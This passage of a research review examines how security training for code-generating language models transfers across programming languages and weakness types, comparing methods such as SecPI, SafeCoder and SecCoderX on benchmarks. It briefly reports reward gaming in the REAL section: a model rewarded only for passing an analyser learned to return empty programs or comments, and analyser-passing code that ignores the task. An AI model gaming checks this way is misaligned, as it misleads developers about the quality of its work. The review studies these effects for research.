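| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 106 | 140 | 142 | 57 | −46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 93 | 107 | 130 | 41 | −56% |

At face value, this is strong transfer. The counts for the two Qwen models fell by about half, but by only 13% and 14% in the test on unseen weakness types. If so, the training of these models carried over better to new languages than to new weakness types.

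The CodeLlama row casts doubt on the whole cross-language table. Its counts are 115 for the base model, 103 for self-play without risk points and 94 for Tree-like Self-Play, and Chen and colleagues give the same three counts when they describe their ordinary C and C++ test. Two tests with different tasks in different languages are very unlikely to produce three identical counts. Either the table contains the C and C++ results, in which case it is no evidence of transfer to other languages, or Chen and colleagues gave the wrong numbers when describing the C and C++ test.

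An appendix lists vulnerabilities by weakness type for what Chen and colleagues label the C and C++ test, but it doesn't settle where the CodeLlama counts came from. For self-play without risk points, the two largest entries are sensitive information exposed in debug mode (38) and cross-site scripting (36). Both are typical of web applications, which developers seldom write in C or C++. But the list also includes use-after-free errors, which ordinary Python and JavaScript can't contain. The ten listed types add up to 155 vulnerabilities, more than any model's total for that method in the cross-language table. The appendix may therefore combine several models, or even both tests.

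Even if the table shows a cross-language test, it supports a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues make. They write that their method produced the fewest vulnerabilities across all four languages, but they report only the total for each model, so a large improvement in Python could hide no change, or a decline, in Go. They also don't give the number of tasks, so readers can't convert the counts into rates. To show that the models could still write working code "in these languages", they cite HumanEval, which contains only Python exercises and doesn't test the security answers.

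In another experiment in the paper, Chen and colleagues trained CodeLlama on SafeCoder's data to improve its Python. Tree-like Self-Play raised the share of the model's answers that passed CodeQL's checks from 55.0% to 75.8% on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python prompts. Because the training was meant to improve Python, this gain is not evidence of transfer from C and C++. They do not report how the model trained on C and C++ performs on the same prompts, which would have allowed a direct comparison. No reliable figures yet support the claim of such transfer, but the researchers have released their code and data, so others could repeat the cross-language test.

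### From Python to C, C++, JavaScript and Go

Wang and colleagues provide better evidence because SecPI, their supervised fine-tuning method, uses only Python training data, while CWEval also has tasks in C, C++, JavaScript and Go.

Most of the weaknesses the models practised avoiding also matter outside Python. The filter that selected the training tasks attached 1,888 weakness labels to them. The five most common were uncontrolled recursion (210), path traversal (201), error messages that reveal too much (133), weak randomness (126) and excessive memory allocation (107). These five make up 41% of the labels, and all of them can occur in the other four languages. Part of the test therefore probably measured whether the models could avoid a familiar weakness in a different syntax.

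The next table compares gains on the non-Python tasks with gains on the whole benchmark, which includes Python. All figures are percentage points over the untrained model. The whole-benchmark gains are differences between rates in the paper's appendix. The three models with "D" in their names learned to reason by training on output from DeepSeek R1.

| Model | Secure-and-functional rate, non-Python | Secure-and-functional rate, all tasks | Secure share of working code, non-Python | Secure share of working code, all tasks |
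|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | +14.0 | +14.0 | +31.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen 32B-D | +5.3 | +7.2 | +19.2 | +21.8 |
| Qwen 14B-D | +6.1 | +7.5 | +23.7 | +21.7 |
| Llama 70B-D | +4.5 | +8.4 | +18.5 | +18.9 |
| Mean | +7.5 | +9.3 | +23.1 | +23.1 |

QwQ 32B gained 14.0 points in the secure-and-functional rate in both columns. This is probably a coincidence rather than a whole-benchmark result that Wang and colleagues copied into the non-Python table, because the other three models' gains differ between the columns and QwQ's own gains in the secure share differ by a point.

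These figures also allow a rough estimate of the transfer ratio, which Wang and colleagues do not report. The secure-and-functional rate is an average over all answers, so the gain on the whole benchmark is a weighted average of the gains on Python and non-Python tasks. If $p$ is the share of tasks in Python, then

$$
\text{gain}_{\text{Python}} = \text{gain}_{\text{non-Python}} + \frac{\text{gain}_{\text{all}} - \text{gain}_{\text{non-Python}}}{p}
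$$

If Python, as one of five languages, makes up a fifth of the tasks, the mean gain on Python is 7.5 + 1.8/0.2, or 16.5 points. The transfer ratio is then 7.5/16.5, or about 0.45, meaning that a little under half of the improvement carried over to the other languages. The ratios for individual models are 1.0 for QwQ 32B, 0.47 for Qwen 14B-D, 0.36 for Qwen 32B-D and 0.19 for Llama 70B-D.

The individual ratios are very uncertain. Llama's estimated gain on Python is 24 points, but a fifth of the benchmark is only about two dozen tasks, so six tasks could account for the whole gain. The average ratio is less sensitive to the assumed share of Python tasks, and would be 0.51 if that share were a quarter. The same paper's experiment on injection and memory safety contains impossible figures, which is another reason not to rely on the exact ratios. But all four models improved on both measures,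 so some transfer from Python to other languages is likely.

The size of the transfer may depend on the language. Wang and colleagues combine C, C++, JavaScript and Go into one average gain of 7.5 points and do not give the number of tasks in each. If half of these tasks were in C and C++ and the models gained nothing on them, the average gain in JavaScript and Go would have been 15 points, close to the estimate for Python. Training would then transfer almost completely to other languages that manage memory automatically and not at all to those that don't. An equal gain in every language would produce the same average. QwQ's improvement on memory safety after training on injection is only weak evidence against the first possibility, because some flaws in that group can occur in any language.

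The secure share rose about three times as much as the secure-and-functional rate, partly because the trained models wrote working code less often. Judging by the two measures, the share of answers that worked across the whole benchmark fell from about 84% to 71% for QwQ 32B and by 5 to 11 points for the other three models. Wang and colleagues report only gains for the non-Python tasks, so the same calculation isn't possible for those tasks. But the gap between the two measures is similar, which suggests that some of the apparent improvement in those languages also came with a loss of working code.

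### Reinforcement learning in five languages

Wu and colleagues trained models with a vulnerability reward model on tasks in C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. They evaluated the models on CWEval, whose Go tasks could have tested transfer to a new language, though the researchers did not set out to test this.

It is not entirely clear whether Wu and colleagues scored the Go tasks in CWEval. They write that they evaluated the models in the same five languages as in training, but CWEval has Go and no Java. Their percentages suggest that they ran the complete benchmark. For example, the 3B Qwen model's share of safe answers rose from 32.77% to 42.02%, which corresponds to 39 and 50 of CWEval's 119 tasks. Their main evaluation doesn't give results for individual languages, so it is unknown how many of the 11 additional safe answers were in Go.

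Wu and colleagues initially trained the reward model on nine languages, including Go and Ruby, so that it would recognise a wide range of flaws. Go is still a held-out language for the code models. Their security training included no Go tasks, so the reward model scored no Go code from them during that training.

Their way of creating tasks helps to separate weaknesses from languages. They started with a vulnerable function from an existing dataset and had a language model suggest kinds of software project where similar code might occur. They then picked one of the five languages at random, and the language model wrote a task in that language likely to provoke the same weakness. A code model can therefore be trained to avoid SQL injection in five languages instead of mainly in the language with the most original examples.

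Randomly assigning languages to weaknesses works less well when a weakness is tied to particular languages. Wu and colleagues illustrate their reward model with an out-of-bounds write (CWE-787), a weakness type that includes buffer overflows. If this weakness were paired with Python, nearly every answer would be safe from it and would get the same security score, because the reward model checks only for this weakness. The remaining differences in reward would come mainly from length and structure, so the task would teach the code model almost nothing about security in either language.

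Reward quality may also vary by language. On PrimeVul, a test set with only C and C++ code, about 50% of the programs the reward model flagged were vulnerable. On R2Vul, which also includes Java and JavaScript, the figure was 73%. The two datasets differ in other ways, and the reward model had trained on other examples from both, so language may not be the cause. If it is, the code models received less reliable feedback in C and C++, where memory errors are most dangerous.

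The same procedure could directly test transfer between languages. Researchers could omit one language from the random draw, keep the mix of weaknesses the same, and use exploit tests to compare the resulting model with one trained on all five languages. If they compared the models only on weaknesses that all five languages share, a smaller gain in the omitted language would be evidence of a failure to transfer, since the model would have practised avoiding the same flaws in the other four.

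## What the trained models appear to have learned

SafeCoder gave almost no protection against weakness types missing from its training data, while SecPI probably gave some. This may be because SafeCoder teaches a model to replace particular insecure patterns, while SecPI teaches it to check for weaknesses it learned about before the security training.

### Two explanations

According to the pattern explanation, training teaches a model to replace insecure pieces of code with safe ones. A model that has seen many repaired database queries learns to write a `?` placeholder where it used to join strings together. This helps when it writes similar queries, and perhaps closely related code such as shell commands, but not when it writes a function that opens a file whose name came from a visitor.

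According to the search explanation, the base model learned about many weaknesses in its original training but usually writes code without checking for them, and security training makes it check. A model that learned to check database queries for weaknesses might also check whether a visitor could enter `../../etc/passwd` as a file name, provided it had already learned about path traversal.

| | Pattern explanation predicts | Search explanation predicts |
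|---|---|---|
| Held-out types | Gains only where the safe code resembles a trained fix | Gains on any type the base model understands |
| Training tasks unrelated to security | No gain | A gain, if the answers include a search for weaknesses |
| Asking an untrained model for secure code | Little effect | Much of the effect of training |

Both could be true of the same model. Suppose the search adds $h$ percentage points on every weakness type and the learned patterns add another $p$ points on the trained types. Then

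$$
\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{h}{h + p}
$$

The ratio is 0 if the model learned only patterns and 1 if it learned only to search. In practice, $h$ would vary between weakness types, because the base model has learned some types better than others.

SecPI's experiment with ordinary programming tasks gives a rough estimate of how much of the improvement came from something other than learned patterns. Training on ordinary tasks raised the secure share of working code by 86% as much as training on security-relevant tasks did, and the secure-and-functional rate by 54% as much. Both figures are probably too high, since the reasoning that accompanied the ordinary tasks could also have taught some patterns.

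### Local and distant flaws

Tree-like Self-Play focuses training on risk points, the single lines where a flaw could arise, so its results by weakness might show what kind of thing the model learns. Chen and colleagues use ordinary self-play, which has no risk points, as the control. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities in the models' answers.

| Weakness | Ordinary self-play | Tree-like Self-Play |
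|---|---|---|
| Sensitive information in debug mode (CWE-215) | 38 | 4 |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 36 | 16 |
| Unchecked return value (CWE-252) | 12 | 0 |
| Buffer overflow (CWE-119) | 32 | 20 |
| Uncontrolled recursion (CWE-674) | 4 | 0 |
| Unchecked return value leading to a null pointer (CWE-690) | 7 | 14 |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 11 | 16 |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 3 | 7 |
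| External control of a file path (CWE-73) | 0 | 4 |
| Uninitialised variable (CWE-457) | 12 | 15 |

These counts are not from the test on unseen weakness types, and it is unclear which test and models produced them. The comparison also leaves out the base model, so Tree-like Self-Play may still have reduced use-after-free errors, but by less than ordinary self-play did.

Chen and colleagues conclude that their method works well when the decision that causes a flaw and the flaw itself are close together, and badly when they are far apart. With an unchecked return value, the fix belongs on the same line as the call. Use after free is different:

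```c
void finish(struct order *o) {
    if (o->cancelled)
        free(o->customer);       /* reasonable on its own */
    update_stock(o);
    /* ... many more lines ... */
    send_receipt(o->customer);   /* reads released memory if cancelled */
}
```

Neither the call to `free` nor the call to `send_receipt` is wrong by itself. The programmer could fix the bug by returning early after releasing the memory, releasing it at the end, or skipping the receipt for cancelled orders, so there is no single insecure line to swap for a standard safe one.

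Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to a "value network" that scores unfinished code and misjudges harmless-looking intermediate steps, but the method they describe has no such component. A simpler explanation is that both programs in a training pair share the secure code before the risk point. If the risk point in the example is `send_receipt`, the shared code already handles the release correctly, so the model never practises avoiding the earlier half of the mistake. In ordinary self-play, the model writes the whole function and can make both halves of the mistake. Chen and colleagues' annotation instructions add to the problem because they call for only the most critical line, even when several could lead to the same weakness.

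The division between local and distant flaws is less clear than this account suggests. CWE-690 begins with an unchecked return value, so a checker could record the same mistake as either CWE-252 or CWE-690. Their combined total falls from 19 to 14, a much smaller change than for either type alone. An out-of-bounds read is a special case of CWE-119, yet the two moved in opposite directions. Code can also check a file path immediately before opening the file, so distance doesn't obviously explain the result for CWE-73. Chance could easily explain the rise from 3 to 7, though it is very unlikely to explain the fall from 38 to 4.

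With those reservations, the results fit the pattern explanation best, because the clearest gains are on flaws that a model can avoid with a local change. The search explanation could also fit if the models understand use after free less well than unchecked return values. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what the base models could do before training.

### Naming the weakness in the prompt

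SecPI tests this more directly by varying how much of the search for weaknesses the model had to do. Wang and colleagues compared three prompts on QwQ 32B. The first was a plain reminder to write secure code without vulnerabilities. The second was a structured prompt that asked the model to identify possible CWEs, write working code and then make sure the code had none of them. The third named the weaknesses relevant to the task.

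With the untrained model, the prompt that named the weaknesses gave the best results on both security measures, and the structured prompt came second. Wang and colleagues then trained the model on answers generated with each prompt. Training on answers from the structured prompt worked best, while training on answers from the prompt that named the weaknesses gave much worse results, below those from using that prompt on the untrained model.

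Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model told the weaknesses in advance treats them as requirements and skips the analysis needed to find them. For example, its reasoning might start from the need to prevent path traversal without working out that the file name comes from outside the program. A model trained on this reasoning doesn't practice finding weaknesses, which it has to do after training, when nobody tells it what they are.

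This counts against the idea that the model learned mainly by copying secure code, because a prompt that produces more secure code should then also produce better training data. But the poor result could have other causes. SecPI removes the security instructions before training, so the reasoning referred to information that was no longer in the task, and these mismatched examples may themselves have harmed training. The weakness labels for the training tasks also came from an automatic filter, so some were probably wrong.

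Prompting alone also reproduces a large part of SecPI's effect. For each condition on CWEval, the next table gives the secure-and-functional rate followed by the secure share of working code, both in per cent.

| Model | No security prompt | Plain reminder | Structured prompt | SecPI, no security prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 48.2 / 57.5 | 54.1 / 66.1 | 60.7 / 77.6 | 62.2 / 87.5 |
| Qwen 32B-D | 46.9 / 63.4 | 41.8 / 62.6 | 48.1 / 75.7 | 54.1 / 85.2 |
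| Qwen 14B-D | 29.6 / 53.7 | 31.1 / 62.3 | 32.9 / 64.7 | 37.1 / 75.4 |
| Llama 70B-D | 40.8 / 60.9 | 45.7 / 68.0 | 46.7 / 73.4 | 49.2 / 79.8 |

Averaged over the four models, the structured prompt achieved about three fifths of SecPI's gain on each measure, so the models must already have known enough to improve that much. The plain reminder achieved only a fifth to a quarter of it, and made Qwen 32B-D slightly worse. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, QwQ 32B was reminded to write secure code and asked for a function that puts a visitor's name into a web page. It removed spaces from the ends of the name, which does nothing to prevent cross-site scripting.

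The rest of SecPI's gain could come from DeepSeek R1, the stronger model that wrote the training answers. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B on its own answers to the structured prompt. The secure share rose by 17.4 points, compared with 30.0 when they used DeepSeek R1's answers, and the secure-and-functional rate rose by 8.6 points, compared with 14.0. QwQ could not have learned new facts about security from its own output, so more than half of the improvement did not require new facts. DeepSeek R1 may have added knowledge, or just more thorough examples of the search. For Qwen 32B-D, training on its own answers raised the secure share by 15.2 points but the secure-and-functional rate by only 0.7.

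The small amount of data needed also suggests that SecPI teaches more than a list of fixes. With 437 training examples, a third of the full set, QwQ had already gained more than 20 points in secure share and nearly 10 in the secure-and-functional rate. Further examples added less and less. A model could learn a general procedure this quickly, but it would probably need more examples of each weakness type to learn separate fixes for dozens of them.

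### What the reasoning mentions

Reasoning models write out their intermediate steps before answering, so Wang and colleagues could check whether trained models mention weaknesses more often. They used three measures:

- **Security reasoning** is the share of reasoning texts containing at least one of 17 general words, such as "attack", "sanitize" or "validation".
- **Keyword coverage** is the average share of a task's known weaknesses for which the reasoning contains a matching term, such as "path traversal" for CWE-22.
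- **Assessed quality** is a score from 0 to 5, converted to a percentage, that GPT-4o mini gives after reading the reasoning and the list of relevant weaknesses.

All three rose together with security for QwQ 32B on CWEval:

| Condition | Security reasoning | Keyword coverage | Assessed quality | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security prompt | 45.5% | 14.5% | 59.1% | 57.5% |
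| Plain reminder | 67.7% | 21.7% | 66.5% | 66.1% |
| Structured prompt | 99.8% | 39.5% | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| SecPI, no security prompt | 100.0% | 51.8% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The first measure, whether the reasoning mentions security in some form, is easy to satisfy because words like "escape", "encode" and "validation" are common in ordinary programming, and a model told to write secure code may just repeat the word "secure". Keyword coverage is more informative because it depends on the weaknesses in the task. After a plain reminder, two thirds of the reasoning texts mentioned security, but average keyword coverage of the relevant weaknesses was only about a fifth.

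Even the trained model's coverage was only about half, although 87.5% of its working code was secure. The keyword lists may be too narrow. The path traversal list, for instance, would miss reasoning that discusses `../` in a file name without using the standard term. But a model may also write safe code without discussing the weakness, as we would expect if the pattern explanation is right.

The correlation doesn't prove that better reasoning caused the safer code. SecPI trains a model on reasoning and code together, so the training could improve each separately. The model might learn to list weaknesses because the training answers contained such lists, and to write safer code because the training code was safer. The correlation across conditions has the same problem, because each prompt changes the entire answer. To establish the cause, researchers would have to change only the reasoning.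 For example, they could delete the passage about cross-site scripting, let the model continue from there, and check whether the code is insecure more often.

One published example does look like a search that changed the answer. Asked to write the welcome message in C, the trained QwQ 32B first calculated how much memory the text needed. It then went back to the task description, found that a web page would display the message, and added code to escape special characters. The untrained model's reasoning never mentioned web security. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how often this happens.

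### Knowledge that the models don't use

*Do LLMs Consider Security?* (2025) looked at answers to programming questions. It assumed at the outset that language models had enough knowledge to warn users about security problems, but reports that they do not always recognise when or how to apply it.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind PROSEC, introduced BRACE in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. The method separates finding a weakness from avoiding it. One model reads the task and predicts which weaknesses might arise. The system looks up their names, descriptions and recommended defences in the CWE catalogue and adds them to the prompt. A second model, which gets no additional training, then writes the code.

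The researchers tested four open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on tasks in C++, Java and Python:

| Added to the task | Code judged safe |
|---|---|
| Plain reminder to write secure code | 33.9% |
| Randomly chosen weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 44.2% |
| Predicted weaknesses, number and name only | 88.0% |
| Predicted weaknesses, with descriptions and defences | 91.2% |

The models needed hardly any explanation of how to avoid a weakness once they had its name. The names contain some guidance themselves. For example, CWE-120 is called "Buffer Copy without Checking Size of Input", which nearly states the fix. The low score for random weaknesses shows that security text in general was not enough.

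These small models were much worse at finding the weaknesses on their own. When each model had to diagnose and repair its own draft, only 54.9% of the code was safe. Training such a model to search would have limited value, because the search would often fail. Six newer commercial models did far better with only a reminder, which raised their average from 21.8% to 84.3%. If security training mainly teaches a model to search, it should transfer better in more capable models. That could be one reason SecPI, which used larger models, seems to transfer better than SafeCoder.

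The size of these effects should be interpreted cautiously. Some tasks request an unsafe function such as `strcpy`, so a model can fail by following instructions. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly attributes insecure defaults to an objective that rewards code for running and satisfying the literal request. A reminder may therefore change which instruction the model prioritizes, as well as whether it considers security. In addition, the checker was a small language model trained on the same dataset, and it agreed with human labels on only 83.8% of a sample of generated Python programs.

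Gains are smaller when measured by exploit tests. Xu, Wu and colleagues gave six open models ten attempts at each CWEval task. The share of tasks with at least one working and secure answer rose from 49.7% without security instructions to 61.9% with a reminder and 69.6% with BRACE.

Naming weaknesses in the prompt can also make it harder for models to produce working code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) reports three runs of 28 server applications from BaxBench, one with direct calls to a model and two with coding agents. Across the three runs, 73 applications worked without a reminder, and 51 of those were secure. When the prompt named the weaknesses that the benchmark tests for, 58 worked, and 49 of those were secure. The secure share of working applications rose from 70% to 84%, but the number of secure, working applications fell by two.

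Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) looked for security knowledge inside the models. In *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*, they trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to distinguish vulnerable from secure programs. They trained a separate probe for each of nine weakness types, using about 50 to 150 examples each. For Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the probes were right 82% of the time. When asked directly, with a description of the weakness and four examples, the same model was right 40% of the time. That is below chance partly because more than a quarter of its replies contained no usable answer.

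The probes show that the activations contain information missing from the model's replies, but not that the model understands the weakness, since a probe can pick up on surface features such as the extra checks that repaired programs tend to contain. Yu and colleagues therefore altered the activations as the model wrote code, pushing them toward the secure side whenever a probe detected a risk. The best version of this method raised the share of the 7B model's code that passed CodeQL's checks from 76.8% to 85.7%. The 3B and 14B models gained only about one percentage point, so the information had a substantial effect in only one of the three models.

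These corrections were specific to each weakness type. A general search would be easier to explain if models also represented security as a single concept. *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) looks for a single direction in the activations that corresponds to security. In an example from Llama 3.1 8B, parts of a secure password-hashing function align with this direction, while parts of a version using the outdated MD5 algorithm point the opposite way. This pair of programs is only an illustration, but a shared direction could help explain transfer between unrelated weaknesses.

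A model may be unable to find some weaknesses however hard it searches. When Yu and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, one of the models later trained with Tree-like Self-Play, whether programs contained a use after free, it identified 2% of the vulnerable programs. It also called 96% of the secure programs secure, so it answered "no" almost regardless of the code. If the model can't tell vulnerable programs from secure ones when asked about this exact weakness, checking its own code for it would rarely help.

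## Scores on benchmarks that the training did not use

Many studies of security training test the trained model on another research group's benchmark instead of keeping some weakness types out of the training. The security training did not use the benchmark's tasks, and the people who wrote them had no reason to favour the method. But the tasks can still involve weaknesses and languages that the training covered, and sometimes the benchmark uses the same checker as the training.

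A single score also hides where a gain came from. If a share $w$ of the tasks involves trained weakness types, the overall gain is

$$
G = w\,g_{\text{trained}} + (1-w)\,g_{\text{new}}
$$

Suppose 60% of a benchmark tests weakness types that were in the training data, and the model's score rises by 12 points. The model may have gained 12 points on every type, or 20 points on the trained types and nothing on new ones. The overall score is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires a separate score on held-out types.

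PROSEC, by Xu and colleagues, and localized preference optimisation, from *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025), both use preference training. The other methods below use reinforcement learning. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced REAL, which rewards the model for code that passes a static analyser and unit tests. SecCoderX, by Wu and colleagues, uses a vulnerability reward model. PurpCode is a reasoning model that Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) trained with rule-based feedback.

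| Method | Training weaknesses and languages | Training checker | Test and its checker | Known overlap | Change in security and functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROSEC | 12 types in one released dataset; C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | Static analyser | CyberSecEval; apparently the same analyser | Languages, checker, probably weakness types | Vulnerable code 51% → 33% (Phi-3-mini) and 52% → 26% (CodeLlama-7B); coding exercises up 4 and 5 points |
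| Localized preference optimisation | 431 types; Python | CodeQL and Bandit | SecurityEval; CodeQL and Bandit | Language, weakness types, both checkers | Insecure code 56% → 11% (StarCoder2-7B); coding exercises up 6 points |
| REAL | 18 types; Python | Its own analyser, plus unit tests | Unused tasks from the training datasets; same analyser and kind of unit test | Everything except the individual tasks | Best combined score at 3 and 7 billion parameters |
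| SecCoderX | 24 types; C, C++, Java, JavaScript, Python | Vulnerability reward model | CyberSecEval (static analyser) and CWEval (exploit tests) | Most languages; weakness types not separated | Safe code up 6 to 9 points on CyberSecEval and 1 to 9 on CWEval; functionality −1 to +2 |
| PurpCode | Not separated in the outside tests | Rule-based feedback | CWEval; exploit tests | Not established | No score from before training for comparison |

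### When the same analyser teaches and grades

Xu and colleagues report that PROSEC's models are 25% to 35% more secure than models trained on SafeCoder's data. These are relative figures. The share of vulnerable code was 11 percentage points lower for Phi-3-mini and 14 points lower for CodeLlama-7B.

Xu and colleagues chose 694 test tasks from CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta's Purple Llama project. The tasks cover 38 combinations of language and weakness that also occur in SafeCoder's data, so the test measures improvement on familiar weaknesses. The analyser that selected PROSEC's training pairs also appears to have graded the answers, whereas SafeCoder's pairs were approved by CodeQL. This would have given PROSEC's models an advantage, even when the two methods used equal amounts of data. In that comparison, 29% of the code was vulnerable after training on PROSEC's data, compared with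 33% after training on SafeCoder's and 41% for the original model.

The paper gives an example of code that passes the analyser without being a proper solution. The task is to list the files in a folder the user names. An insecure program inserts the folder name into a shell command, so a visitor could add a second command that deletes files. A model may instead write a program that runs the same example command whatever folder the user names. The analyser finds no injection because no outside text reaches the command. Xu and colleagues kept such programs out of their preferred answers by repairing vulnerable code instead of picking any answer that passed, but a program like this would still count as secure at test time.

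The average gain can also hide large differences between trained languages. PROSEC's training data covers C, C++, Java, JavaScript and Python. Phi-4-mini's rate of vulnerable code fell by 15 points in C and 19 in C++, but by about 1 point or less in the other three languages.

### Localized preference optimisation and 431 weakness types

*Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduces DiSCo, a dataset that covers 431 weakness types. The researchers collected 534 descriptions of security issues from MITRE's website and the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and combined them with 75 Python libraries where security problems are common. For each of 10,000 combinations, GPT-4o wrote a short task, an insecure program, a secure version and an explanation of the difference. CodeQL and Bandit found problems in 37% of the supposedly secure programs, so GPT-4o revised them once using the analysers'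 findings, which reduced the figure to 13%.

The researchers first trained models to write the explanation and then the secure code. They followed this with preference training that concentrates on the tokens that differ between the two programs:

$$
\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma(\Delta-\gamma) + \alpha\sum_t (1-m^+_t)\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t)\Big]
$$

$$
\Delta = \frac{\beta}{|y^+|}\sum_t m^+_t\log\pi_\theta(y^+_t) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|}\sum_t m^-_t\log\pi_\theta(y^-_t)
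$$

$y^+$ is the secure answer and $y^-$ is the insecure one. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for tokens that appear only in the answer being scored and 0 for the rest, and $\gamma$ is the target margin between the two scores. Each probability also depends on the task and the preceding tokens. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, trains the model to imitate everything outside the mask, including the explanation, and this stops the model from forgetting how to write the rest of the program.

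The masks mark every difference, whether or not it matters for security. In one published pair, the insecure program downloads a web page using an outdated encryption protocol and doesn't verify the site's certificate. The secure version fixes both problems but also adds a time limit and error handling. The insecure program wouldn't run, because it passes Python's `requests.get` an argument that the function does not accept. The model therefore also learns the difference between careless and careful code from such a pair.

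This study also includes a real held-out test. The researchers removed from DiSCo every weakness type that occurs in the benchmarks SecurityEval and LLMSecEval, then trained StarCoder2-7B on the rest. The table compares the resulting model's SecurityEval results with those of other versions of StarCoder2-7B. HumanEvalX is a set of short programming exercises, and the researchers used only the Python ones.

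| Version of StarCoder2-7B | Insecure code on SecurityEval | Exercises solved on HumanEvalX |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.3% | 33.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on DiSCo | 31.6% | 38.2% |
| Full method | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| Full method, tested weakness types removed | 16.6% | – |
| Without token masks | 32.0% | 38.3% |
| Without the imitation term | 8.0% | 27.4% |
| Without written explanations | 12.2% | 18.8% |

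Insecure code fell by 39.7 points when the tested weakness types were missing from training and by 44.9 when they were present. The transfer ratio is therefore 0.88, and it is 0.89 for LLMSecEval. SafeCoder's ratios were close to zero for three of its four models. SafeCoder also trains only on the tokens that differ, so token masks alone don't explain the gap.

The breadth of the training data is a plausible explanation. The data covers hundreds of weakness types, so many close relatives of the tested ones remain after those are removed. The researchers split by CWE number and do not describe removing related types. They also attribute the result to DiSCo's coverage, noting that weaknesses are "intertwined". A model that performs well under these conditions has learned something useful, but the experiment is closer to RESCUE's split than to SecPI's, which separates injection from memory safety.

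The choice of checkers also gives the trained model an advantage, because CodeQL and Bandit guided the revision of the training data and then graded the tests. The researchers took training issues from the analysers' documentation and describe SecurityEval as partly derived from examples in such documentation, so some of the same documentation may have supplied both training and test material. Even with a CWE number removed from the training data, the model can still learn general coding habits that score well on those two analysers.

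The researchers also didn't test whether the answers to the security tasks worked, and the analysers examined only code that could be parsed. For security tasks, the trained models were given a prompt ending with a heading that prompted them to discuss security first, while the prompt for the exercises led straight to the code. A model could therefore solve the exercises as well as it did before training and still write poor code after a security discussion.

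One comparison suggests that counting analyser findings favours simple programs. The trained StarCoder2-7B solved 39% of the exercises and wrote insecure code in 11% of its SecurityEval answers. GPT-4o solved 88% of the exercises but wrote insecure code in 53% of its SecurityEval answers, even with a reminder to think about security. StarCoder2-7B may write more secure code, but an analyser also finds fewer problems in programs that do less.

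In the ablations, leaving out the written explanations hardly changed the share of insecure code, while removing the token masks nearly tripled it. Most of this method's measured gain therefore seems to come from training that targets particular tokens, rather than from teaching the model to search for weaknesses. The gain still extends to CWE numbers absent from training.

### A new task from the same dataset

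Yao and colleagues built REAL's analyser because they found CodeQL ineffective on their tasks. The analyser follows data through a program from a source, such as a web form, to a sink, such as a database call. If the data can reach the sink without passing through a protection the analyser recognises, the program fails. Like SecureCodeRL, REAL uses a weighted sum of a quality score and a functional score as its reward. The quality score is 1 if the analyser finds no problem and 0 otherwise, and the functional score is the share of unit tests passed. Code that cannot run gets −1. The functional score proved necessary in early experiments, when a model rewarded only for quality learned to return empty programs or comments.

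The analyser checks each answer for several weaknesses, so the model doesn't earn the quality reward if it fixes one flaw but leaves another that the analyser can detect. But the analyser uses cautious rules of thumb to recognise protection, so it may reject a safe program that protects its data in an unfamiliar way. Yao and colleagues accept this trade-off because they hope to steer the model toward code that is easier to analyse.

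The security experiments used two datasets. One had 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks, and the other, which covers only SQL injection, had 339 and 85. REAL had the best combined score for security and functionality except on the larger dataset with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, where supervised fine-tuning did slightly better. This is good evidence that the model learned more than the answers to individual tasks. It is not evidence of transfer as defined here, because training and testing used the same weakness types, language and checker. The SQL injection test tasks may not even be very new to the model, because GPT-4.1 wrote that dataset by modifying a set of seed programs, and close variants could have ended up in both the training and test sets. A later experiment, which trained with a different security reward and kept an independent test, is more informative.

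### How SecCoderX's reward works

SecCoderX comes closer to a fair test because neither benchmark uses its training checker. Its 24,000 prompts cover 24 weakness types, with at most about 1,000 prompts for each, so the commonest flaws do not dominate. For each prompt, the model writes ten answers, and the reward combines security with similarity to the model's original answer:

$$
r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{AST}})
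$$

The security score $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The length score $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the answer has between 30% fewer and 50% more lines than the original, −0.5 if it is up to 50% shorter, and −2 beyond those limits. The structural score $r_{\text{AST}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and compares the two programs' syntax trees, which represent how their statements fit together, ignoring names. Correct formatting earns 1 point. This gives the following totals for correctly formatted answers:

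| Answer | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Secure, similar length | 6 to 8 |
| Insecure, similar length | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Empty, judged secure | −3 |
| Secure, 60% longer | −7 to −3 |

Small repairs score very well. But if a ten-line function needs six more lines to be safe, the secure version scores far below the insecure original. Among answers that break the length limits, the formula oddly gives larger penalties to those whose structure matches the original more closely.

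The length score seems to have helped, since the share of safe code fell when Wu and colleagues removed it. They suggest that it keeps the model's search to small repairs rather than unrelated programs. It may still make a model less likely to learn fixes that require larger changes.

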